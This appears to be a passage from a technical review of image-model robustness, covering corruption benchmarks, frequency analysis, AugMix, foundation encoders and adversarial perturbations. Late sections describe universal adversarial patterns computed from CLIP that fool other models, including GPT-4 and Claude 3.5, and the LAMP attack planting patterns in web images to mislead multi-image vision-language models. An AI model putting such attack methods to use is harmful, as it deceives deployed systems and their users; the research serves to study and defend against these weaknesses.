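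Published figures for noise and for UAPs are hard to compare because papers on UAPs usually report fooling ratios and papers on ImageNet-C report error rates. A fooling ratio counts only labels that changed, whereas an error rate under noise may consist mostly of images that the network also misclassifies when they are clean. Suppose a network misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, as AlexNet does, and noise or a UAP changes 10% of its predicted labels. The error rate falls to 33.5% if every change corrects a mistake, and rises to 53.5% if every change replaces a correct label with a wrong one. In general, for a clean error e and a fooling ratio F, the new error rate lies between |F − e| and F + e, with a ceiling of 100%.

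### High and low frequencies

The direction of a perturbation explains why adversarial perturbations do more damage than random noise, but not why training with noise makes a model more robust to some blurs and less robust to fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for an explanation in spatial frequency.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes, such as a sky getting paler towards the horizon, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur, edges and grain. Most of the energy in ordinary photographs is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Blur removes fine detail, so it also acts mainly on high frequencies, while fog and reduced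 contrast mostly alter the low ones.

Yin and colleagues test which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding a single wave of fixed L2 norm to the test images and recording the error rate. They repeat this for every wave and plot the error rates as a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training was sensitive to perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made it much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. On images with noise at only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained in either of those ways.

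The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C show the same trade-off. The "low-pass" network has a filter in front that removes high frequencies from every image. mCE is relative to the ordinary network, not to AlexNet.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
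| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 64 |

Whether adversarial training improves corruption robustness on this benchmark depends on the metric, because it raises average accuracy by almost four points but gives a worse mCE than ordinary training. mCE divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's error rate before averaging. The ordinary network makes few errors in fog, so fog gets a large weight, and adversarial training nearly triples the errors there.

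The low-pass network is good evidence for the frequency account because, without training on noise or attacks, it improves on noise and blur and gets worse on fog and contrast, as the account predicts. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also tested the opposite filter, which removes the lowest frequencies. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% at low contrast, but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% under Gaussian noise.

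One experiment did not fit this account. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same energy at each frequency as CIFAR-10-C's fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on actual fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. The researchers suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but can't ignore low ones because they hold most of the picture. Frequency is therefore a good predictor of how training affects robustness to noise and blur, but a poor one for fog.

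Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found the same trade-off with a different method. They added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring activations in the network's first layer, which smooths out the response to grain. With AugMix plus this penalty, a ResNet-18's average error on the corrupted images of 100 ImageNet classes fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, but its clean error rose from 11.8% to 14.8%, and it did worse on fog, contrast and brightness. They then trained one network for high-frequency corruptions and another, using contrast changes, for low-frequency ones. Averaging the two networks' predictions improved results on both clean and corrupted images, but it requires running both networks.

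AugMix seems to avoid most of this trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues drew heat maps of three CIFAR-10 networks' error rates at different frequencies. The network with ordinary training had error rates above 80% at high frequencies, and the one trained with Cutout did little better. The AugMix network was much more robust at middle and high frequencies and stayed robust at low ones. In a test by Yin and colleagues, AutoAugment, which also mixes many kinds of operation, improved robustness to every corruption except pixelation. Training on varied images apparently doesn't bias a network towards one end of the frequency spectrum the way training on noise does.

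Such a map describes a particular network and can't be assumed to apply to others. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

Adversarial perturbations are not confined to one frequency band either. Those made for an ordinary network contained more high-frequency energy than photographs do, but those made for an adversarially trained network shifted to low frequencies. Researchers have often assumed that the perturbations consist of high frequencies, and several failed defences tried to remove them by JPEG compression. An attacker searches wherever errors are easy to find, so if a defence filters out one band, the attacker can still use the others.

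Yin and colleagues also found that a single well-chosen wave can work as a universal attack. Waves with an L2 norm of 24 on the 0-to-1 scale cut ImageNet accuracy below 10%, although the objects remained easy to recognise. Such a wave is smaller than Gaussian noise at ImageNet-C's severity 2, even if the norm applies to each colour channel separately. An ordinary ResNet-50 still classified an average of 44.9% of images correctly across all five severities of that noise.

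### Do adversarial examples and errors in noise share a cause?

Ford and colleagues take the opposing view, that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two signs of the same weakness. They argue that if a network misclassifies some noisy copies of an image, then in a space with thousands of dimensions, some misclassified points will almost inevitably lie close to the original.

Part of this argument is a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, the same distance as in the formula for linear classifiers. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an error rate of 10%, that distance is 0.13, while the noise has a length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier can keep errors further from the noisy copies only by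 making fewer errors in noise.

The theorem is about distances from noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. For clean images, Ford and colleagues rely on the experiments described earlier, whose results roughly matched the linear formula.

If their view is right, progress on one problem should bring progress on the other, and on CIFAR-10 it did. Adversarial training made the network more accurate in noise, and noise training moved errors further from the clean images, though each method helped more with the problem it was designed for. A defence that moves errors further away should therefore also improve accuracy in Gaussian noise, which gives a simple test of new defences. Ford and colleagues applied this test to several published defences that other researchers had broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none of them improved accuracy in the noise.

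One exception was an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which resisted small adversarial perturbations but did not become more robust to noise. The researchers attribute this to its decision boundary, which is far from flat.

The shared cause also does not apply to every corruption. In the same study, accuracy at the most severe contrast reduction was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns Gaussian noise. Reducing contrast moves an image in a specific direction, and the error rate in random noise gives little information about any one direction.

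Rusak and colleagues conclude that robustness to adversarial perturbations, including universal ones, does not imply robustness to corruptions. On the full ImageNet, they found that an adversarially trained model was slightly worse than an ordinary one on elastic distortion and JPEG compression and much worse on other corruptions. An earlier study by Daniel Kang and colleagues had found gains on the first two, but with only 100 classes. There was some sign of transfer in the reverse direction, as Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network was slightly more accurate under adversarial attack than an ordinary ResNet-50.

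The results for blur also conflict. In Yin and colleagues' table, adversarial training raised accuracy on Gaussian blur by more than nine points. In "The Many Faces of Robustness", an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an error rate of 74% on ImageNet-C's blurs, compared with 65% for ordinary training. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and on ImageNet this loss may outweigh the gain in robustness. The claim of a shared cause is well supported for Gaussian noise on small images, but not for corruptions in general.

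### Adversarial training and AugMix on the same networks

Hendrycks and colleagues tested adversarial training and AugMix on the same four CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives averages over the four networks, with the flip probability in the last column. CutMix replaces part of each training image with part of another.

| Training | Clean error | CIFAR-10-C error | Increase | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
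| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% | 23.6 points | 4.3% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 25.3 points | 4.9% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 25.3 points | 5.2% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 18.3 points | 3.6% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% | 21.0 points | 4.3% |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% | 9.9 points | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 7.4 points | 1.6% |

Adversarial training makes a network more stable but barely improves its error rate on corrupted images. Corruptions add only 9.9 points to its clean error, instead of 23.6, and it halves the number of flips, but the network starts with more than three times as many errors on clean images. AugMix is better in every column.

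Cutout and CutMix are a warning in the other direction. They improve clean accuracy and make both corruption error and flips worse.

Combining AugMix with adversarial training can lose most of AugMix's benefit on corrupted images. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with each method and with both. Accuracy on corrupted images was 48.5% with ordinary training, 62.7% with AugMix, 47.7% with adversarial training and 51.4% with both. Adversarial training, with or without AugMix, also lowered accuracy on clean images from 78% to about 61%, which limited how accurate the networks could be on corrupted ones.

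### Augmentation helps most on similar corruptions

AugMix's lead on CIFAR-10-C is partly due to what that benchmark contains. Mintun and colleagues showed this with a measure of how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption. They describe an alteration t by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer,

f(t) = average over images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

where h(x) is that layer's output. The minimal sample distance is then the distance from a corruption's average f to the nearest of 100,000 randomly drawn augmentations.

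The distance to a corruption must be measured from the nearest augmentation, not the average one. A broad method such as AugMix produces a few alterations close to each of many corruptions, but its average alteration is close to none of them. Networks appear to need only those few close alterations. Solarising, for example, reduced both the distance to impulse noise and the error on it, presumably because both scatter bright pixels over the image, but it had little effect on the distance to motion blur. Sideways shifts reduced the distance to motion blur and the error on it, but had little effect on the distance to impulse noise.

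The measure has failures. It predicted errors poorly for brightness, and for AutoAugment in fog.

If resemblance matters this much, gains on ImageNet-C should shrink on corruptions of a different kind. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns, and chose the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They matched the average difficulty of the two sets, so that a normally trained network makes about as many errors on both, and fixed the selection before looking at any augmentation method's results.

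The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50. The last column is the improvement on ImageNet-C-bar as a share of the improvement on ImageNet-C, both measured against ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square region of each training image.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
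| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. The broad methods generally hold up better than those built around noise, as one would expect if broader augmentation makes it more likely that some training image resembles a new corruption.

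ImageNet-C-bar is not harder for robust models in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and a network pretrained on a very large collection of images. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two did worse by at most 1.1 points.

When methods are ranked by their average error over ten corruptions, a slightly different choice of corruptions could change the ranking. AugMix reduced the error on one kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Without that noise and a checkerboard pattern, AugMix's average error would be 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, and AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have no real advantage over ordinary training.

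Mintun and colleagues compare tuning a model on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to tuning one on 15 examples, which nobody in ordinary machine learning would trust. They recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for a final test, and ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are unsuitable for this. Resemblance may also explain why researchers disagree about whether synthetic benchmarks predict accuracy on natural photographs. Photographs with real blur resemble synthetically blurred images more than a new collection of sharp photographs does.

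### AugMix under attack

There are few direct measurements of AugMix-trained networks under universal perturbations. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, compared many such attacks with an L-infinity limit of 10 and also tested defences. Their list of main findings includes only one defence, adversarial training with L-infinity perturbations, which made networks more robust to various types of universal perturbation.

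Results for other attacks suggest what to expect. *The Power of Many* (2025) includes an AugMix-trained Wide ResNet in a comparison of adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy is 92.0% on clean images and between 3% and 5% in four of the robustness tests. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, its accuracy in the same four tests ranges from 17% to 52%, so the severity of the weakness varies by dataset.

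Augmentation methods look more robust under weaker attacks. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reviews tests with FGSM, an attack that takes only one gradient step. On CIFAR-100, AugMix and Mixup did better than methods that paste image regions together, but on ImageNet a pasting method came first, and the survey calls the evidence inconclusive. A method that included adversarial training was the clear winner.

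AugMix helps when the attack resembles its own operations. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks by trying ten random spatial transformations of each image and keeping the worst. Accuracy was 30.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% with AugMix, which trains on rotated and shifted images. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) doesn't resemble any of AugMix's operations, so AugMix probably gives much less protection against one. A simple experiment could test this by computing a new UAP against an AugMix network and an otherwise identical ordinary one, then comparing their accuracy.

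### Training for both in medical imaging

Hospitals may need both kinds of robustness, because scanners differ and a manipulated image could lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* compares seven training methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. It measures accuracy under PGD attacks of increasing strength, and the Brier score under changes in contrast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes.

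On X-rays, each specialised method improved robustness only to the kind of change it targeted. Adversarially trained models were the most accurate under strong attacks but were sensitive to changes in contrast. Models trained with AugMix or plain contrast augmentation handled contrast changes best but were less robust to attacks.

The paper's own method combines the two. If δ is the adversarial perturbation for image x, and g(x) an AugMix copy, training minimises

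L( f(x + δ), y ) + λ JS( f(x); f(g(x)); f(x + δ) )

An earlier combination, RobustAugMix, had the same second term but applied the classification loss to the clean image. Applying that loss to the attacked image trains the network to classify the image correctly as well as consistently.

The change helped considerably on ultrasound, where the new method stayed above 70% accuracy under the strongest attack while RobustAugMix fell to about 30%. Adversarial training alone was still better under attack, and the new method lost some accuracy on clean images. On X-rays, the new method came within 3 to 5 points of adversarial training under strong attacks and kept a good Brier score when the contrast changed. On mammograms, it beat every other method under all but the strongest attacks, although adversarial training itself was at most about five points better than ordinary training at most attack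 strengths.

These results suggest that one network can have both kinds of robustness if its training includes both kinds of change. They are weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar scanners, because the methods that did well on altered contrast, including AugMix, trained networks on the same contrast changes that appeared in the test. Ordinary and adversarial training did not include those changes.

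## Encoders trained on web-scale data, from 2021

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on ImageNet or CIFAR alone. CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned images, and many later encoders used even larger collections. These encoders do far better on ImageNet-C. The best one in a 2025 comparison has an mCE of 19.6, against 76.7 for ResNet-50, so it makes about a quarter as many errors on corrupted images. However, adversarial patterns still cause such encoders to misclassify images.

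### ImageNet-C scores in 2025

The score of 19.6 comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a vision transformer of about 7 billion parameters, nearly 300 times as many as ResNet-50. DINOv3 is self-supervised, meaning it learned from images without labels or captions. The comparison also includes encoders that learned from captioned images, such as SigLIP 2 and PE-core.

The DINOv3 team tested every encoder with a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on ImageNet's clean training images to turn the frozen encoder's output into a class label. Input images were 448 or 512 pixels per side. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many points corruption adds to the clean error. It is mCE multiplied by AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C (about 79%), minus the clean error.

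| Encoder | Clean error | mCE | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019 result) | 23.9% | 76.7 | 37 points |
| Franca | 15.2% | 40.0 | 16 points |
| EVA-CLIP | 12.1% | 33.0 | 14 points |
| Web-DINO | 14.1% | 31.2 | 11 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 30.0 | 13 points |
| AIMv2 | 12.1% | 29.5 | 11 points |
| DINOv2 | 12.7% | 24.1 | 6 points |
| PE-core | 10.7% | 22.7 | 7 points |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 19.6 | 4 points |

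Better clean accuracy explained most of the progress on ImageNet-C from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Corruption now adds far fewer errors, so clean accuracy no longer explains most of it. Among the best encoders, clean accuracy also predicts the ImageNet-C score poorly. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but corruption lowers its accuracy by about three times as many points.

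A model that is robust on average can still be vulnerable to particular corruptions. According to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur lowers the ImageNet accuracy of a large CLIP model by 9.4% when the model classifies from class names alone. Frost lowers the accuracy of a linear probe on DINOv2 by 3.3% on Food101, a dataset of food images.

### Architecture, size and data

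DINOv3 differs from ResNet-50 in architecture, size, training method, data and image resolution, so the two scores alone don't reveal what caused the gain. Narrower comparisons help. *DINOv2* (2023) tested several vision transformers with linear probes at 224 pixels, the usual resolution for ResNet-50:

| Encoder | Network | Training images | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 61.4 |
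| DINO | ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 56.6 |
| DINOv2, smallest version | ViT-S | 142 million | 54.4 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-G | LAION-2B, about 2 billion | 45.3 |
| iBOT | ViT-L | ImageNet-22k, about 14 million | 43.9 |

The letters S, B, L, H, g and G stand for increasingly large networks. MAE and DINO were not trained on web-scale data, yet they score 15 to 20 points better than ResNet-50. The transformer design may not be the reason, since both networks are also larger than ResNet-50 and were trained without labels. Methods like DINO also train on blurred and recoloured copies of each image, so part of their gain may come from data augmentation.

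More training images don't guarantee a better score. OpenCLIP was trained on over 100 times as many images as iBOT and used a larger network, but scored slightly lower. More data helped when the network stayed the same, as in the earlier test of ResNeXt-101 with Instagram images.

The effect of size is easier to isolate in DINOv2's smaller versions, which learned by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. All of them had the same teacher and the same 142 million images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) lists an mCE of 54.3 for the ViT-S version, 42.8 for ViT-B and 31.4 for ViT-L. Increasing the network's size therefore lowered mCE by about 23 points without any new data.

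The same paper also reports results for Proteus, a set of student models distilled from DINOv2 models using only ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. They scored 50.5, 38.6 and 29.9 at the same three sizes, slightly better than DINOv2's own versions. A network can therefore become robust without training on a web collection itself, although its teacher had trained on one. The students' advantage did not extend to ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, where the ViT-B student scored 52.4% and the DINOv2 model 55.5%. Training on ImageNet pictures may help specifically with corrupted versions of them.

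### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

ImageNet-C's designers wanted to test models on corruptions absent from their training data. It was reasonable to assume that networks trained on ImageNet had not seen these corruptions, but the web is full of grainy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, for terms related to ImageNet-C's corruptions. They easily found pictures resembling its noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

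They therefore built a benchmark from six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. It uses 4,368 ImageNet validation images in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and each distortion has five levels. They set the highest level so that either people or a ViT-B model could do no better than guess. Nineteen people also took the test, with 2.5 seconds to view each image and two seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels:

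| Distortion | Effect on the image | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates colours | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% |
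| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with pieces of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |

To check that these distortions are less familiar, Li and colleagues calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also counted LAION-C's greater difficulty as evidence of unfamiliarity. This evidence is weaker, because a distortion can also be difficult if it destroys more of the picture.

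If web-trained models were robust only to corruptions they had already seen, they should lose their advantage on LAION-C. They didn't:

| Model | Pretraining | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million images | 67.5% |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 57.8% |
| ViT-H, CLIP | LAION-2B | 57.3% |
| Best people | – | 55.2% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP | LAION-2B | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 54.1% |
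| ViT-B, patches of 16 pixels | ImageNet-21k | 47.1% |
| Average person | – | 47.0% |
| ViT-B, CLIP, patches of 32 pixels | LAION-2B | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 19.9% |

All the pretrained image classifiers in this table were fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. Familiarity with noise and blur may explain part of the gain on ImageNet-C, but it can't explain why EVA-G scores 48 points higher than ResNet-50 on mosaics, stickers and similar images. To measure its effect on ImageNet-C, researchers would have to remove the corrupted pictures from a web collection and retrain the same model.

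The table also suggests that architecture matters less than one might expect. ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional network, comes within three points of a large vision transformer trained on the same dataset. A fivefold increase in data did not help when comparing the two large CLIP transformers. The ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k did better than the one trained on LAION-2B, though its smaller patches may explain some of the difference.

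Li and colleagues suggest that models such as EVA cope well with covered images because they learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. The results for BEiT-v2-L, which was trained similarly, only partly support this explanation. It reaches 43.8% on stickers, compared with 22.4% for the CLIP ViT-L, but just 11.8% on geometric shapes.

A high score also doesn't prove that a model recognises the object. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think that models then rely on what remains of the background, which helps on this test but would cause errors when an object appears in an unusual place.

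To find out how much information the distortions leave, they fine-tuned the ViT-H model on more than 336,000 distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so the images evidently contain more usable information than the original model could extract. Two of the accuracies before fine-tuning are uncertain. The main results give 64.4% on geometric shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but the results by level average about 12% and 45%.

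### What corruption does to CLIP's image vectors

Large studies of CLIP find that its robustness varies with the kind of change in the image. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP with other ImageNet models on photographs that differ in properties such as pose, background and object size. CLIP models had higher effective robustness on six of ten properties, including colour, texture and shape. They did worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds.

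Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, describes that study as testing 84 CLIP models under ten corruption types. The "ten" may refer to the ten visual properties, which are not corruptions. According to Erol, the study also found that the encoder's architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur and that fine-tuning can weaken a useful tendency to rely on shape.

*Mint* (2025) looked at the image vectors themselves. It measured how far apart CLIP places different classes by calculating the variance between them:

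V = (1/C) × sum over classes c of ‖ z̄_c − z̄ ‖²

Here C is the number of classes, z̄_c is the average image vector of class c, and z̄ is the average over all classes. As severity increased, this variance fell for all 15 corruption types. The variance within each class fell too, so the vectors as a whole moved closer together. *Mint* calls this variance collapse.

A one-dimensional example shows why this can cause errors. Suppose cats have an average value of 3 and dogs an average of 1, and CLIP's text vectors put the boundary at 2. The variance between the classes is 1. If noise moves the averages to 1.6 and 1.2, the variance falls to 0.04. Most cats are now on the dog side of the boundary, because the text vectors have not moved with the images. The classes may still be separable if the values within each class are also closer together.

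The variance between classes correlated extremely strongly with accuracy. The correlation doesn't prove that the collapse causes the errors, since a loss of visible detail could produce both.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) studied classifiers that use CLIP to score named concepts and then derive a label from the scores. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, corruption at severity 5 reduced accuracy from 75–78% to 16–29% and changed the highest-scoring concept in at least 89% of images. Yet the average cosine similarity between clean and corrupted vectors was 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, and the paper describes the direction as largely preserved.

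A cosine of 0.73 is an angle of about 43 degrees, which is not small. The loss of information can also be larger than the cosine suggests if all the image vectors have much in common. Suppose a shared component makes up 60% of each vector's squared length and the part that distinguishes one image from another makes up 40%. If corruption leaves the shared component alone but reduces the cosine between the old and new distinguishing parts to about a third, the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.33, or 0.73, even though most of what separates one bird from another has changed.

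Cosine similarity can still be useful for comparing corruptions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* fitted a linear model on half of a dataset and found that cosine similarity predicted accuracy on the other half with little error. But the relation between the two has to be measured for each task, since a similarity of 0.73 doesn't correspond to a fixed accuracy.

### Attacks on self-supervised encoders

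Progress on corruptions has not brought comparable progress against adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels. All eight were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, so the comparison tests the training method, not the effect of web-scale data.

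The attacks included image-specific perturbations and universal ones (UAPs). The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for the original 2016 UAP algorithm and FG-UAP, a newer attack.

| Training | Clean | Image-specific, average | UAPs, average | 2016 UAP | FG-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
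| BYOL | 74.6 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 20.3 | 1.8 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 33.1 | 41.3 | 13.2 | 2.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 1.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. The results support this for MoCo v3 and BYOL, but not for SwAV, which does worse than the supervised model under both kinds of attack. The averages also depend on weak attacks, including one that changes a single pixel and lowers accuracy by only about two or three points. Under a strong PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 1, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy is 1.2% or less for all eight models.

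The advantage mostly disappears on other tasks. When the researchers used the frozen encoders to outline objects in photographs, attacks reduced the score by 73% to 78%, regardless of how the encoder was trained. For detecting people, the reduction was 75% to 85%.

Using a transformer instead of a ResNet does not reliably help either. DINO lost 55% of its accuracy on average as a ResNet and 46% as a small vision transformer, but MoCo v3 lost 46% as a ResNet and 61% as a transformer. Longer training helped slightly, with SwAV losing 60% of its accuracy after 100 epochs of training and 57% after 800.

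The effect of more data is visible in Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy's *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, which adds results for DINOv2. The table sets its ViT-B version beside a DINO model of the same class that learned from ImageNet alone:

| Accuracy | DINO, ViT-B | DINOv2, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.28 million | over 140 million |
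| Clean | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| Image-specific attacks, average | 42.6% | 40.5% |
| UAPs, average | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| 2016 UAP algorithm | 8.5% | 20.2% |
| FG-UAP | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Strong PGD | 8.4% | 0.7% |

DINOv2 is more accurate on clean images but, on average, slightly less accurate under attack. Distillation may contribute to this, since the smaller DINOv2 models learned from a larger one. The UAP averages also call for caution, because one attack reduced all seven transformers to exactly 0.10% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, but hardly affected most of the ResNets. This could be a real weakness of transformers, but a technical failure would produce the same figure.

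### Universal patterns computed from CLIP

Attackers can also use a popular encoder as a substitute for models they can't access. Earlier targeted patterns, such as the sea-lion pattern for ResNet-152, transferred poorly between networks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) computed targeted universal patterns from a single public CLIP model and public images, then tested them on 85 other models.

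Target models assigned up to 85.1% of images to the chosen class on ImageNet and up to 99.4% on CIFAR-10. The rate reached 84% for image search engines and 80% for the vision-language models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, both now old. These are the highest rates for each group, not averages, but they show that a pattern can carry over to models trained quite differently. One likely reason is that CLIP learned features of so many kinds of object that a pattern built from them also resembles the chosen class to other networks.

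Huang, Erfani and colleagues aimed for even wider transfer with X-Transfer (2025). According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *xtransferbench*, its collection of universal patterns transfers across kinds of data, model architectures and tasks at once, and is effective against "any model and any task". That claim is too broad, given how much success rates vary between models and datasets in other experiments.

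In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) studied models that take several images at once. An attacker may control only some of those images, such as an advertisement on a web page with many other pictures. The researchers computed universal patterns on one model, Mantis-CLIP, with an L-infinity limit of 12/255. They added the patterns to two images per question and tested seven models, including Mantis-CLIP.

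The attack success rate, the share of attacked questions that a model answered incorrectly, averaged 75.8%. The best earlier attack for each setting averaged 56.3%. Success ranged from 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP to 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, so the patterns did no better on the model used to compute them than on the others. The rates varied more between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
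|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | 39.4% | 59.7% |
| Q-Bench | 52.5% | 76.0% |
| Mantis-Eval | 59.4% | 77.7% |
| MVBench | 63.1% | 80.0% |
| BLINK | 66.9% | 85.7% |

Some of this variation may come from the questions. On NLVR2, a model only has to decide whether a statement about two images is true, so random guessing would give a 50% error rate. BLINK is difficult for many models even without an attack. To isolate the harm done by the patterns, one would subtract each model's error rate on the unaltered images and compare the result with the increase caused by random noise of the same size.

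## Corruption tests on multimodal models, from 2022

A vision-language model (VLM) can get some answers right from the question alone, so it can score well even on badly corrupted images. The first corruption benchmarks for multimodal models mostly reported how far scores fell. *VLM-RobustBench*, from March 2026, also reports each model's score with no image, which makes the drops easier to interpret.

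### The first benchmarks, 2022–2024

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, tested 12 models on five tasks, including captioning images and matching them with captions. They used 17 image perturbations, most of them from ImageNet-C, and 16 text perturbations such as typing errors and swapped words. Their measure is the share of the clean score that a model loses:

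(clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

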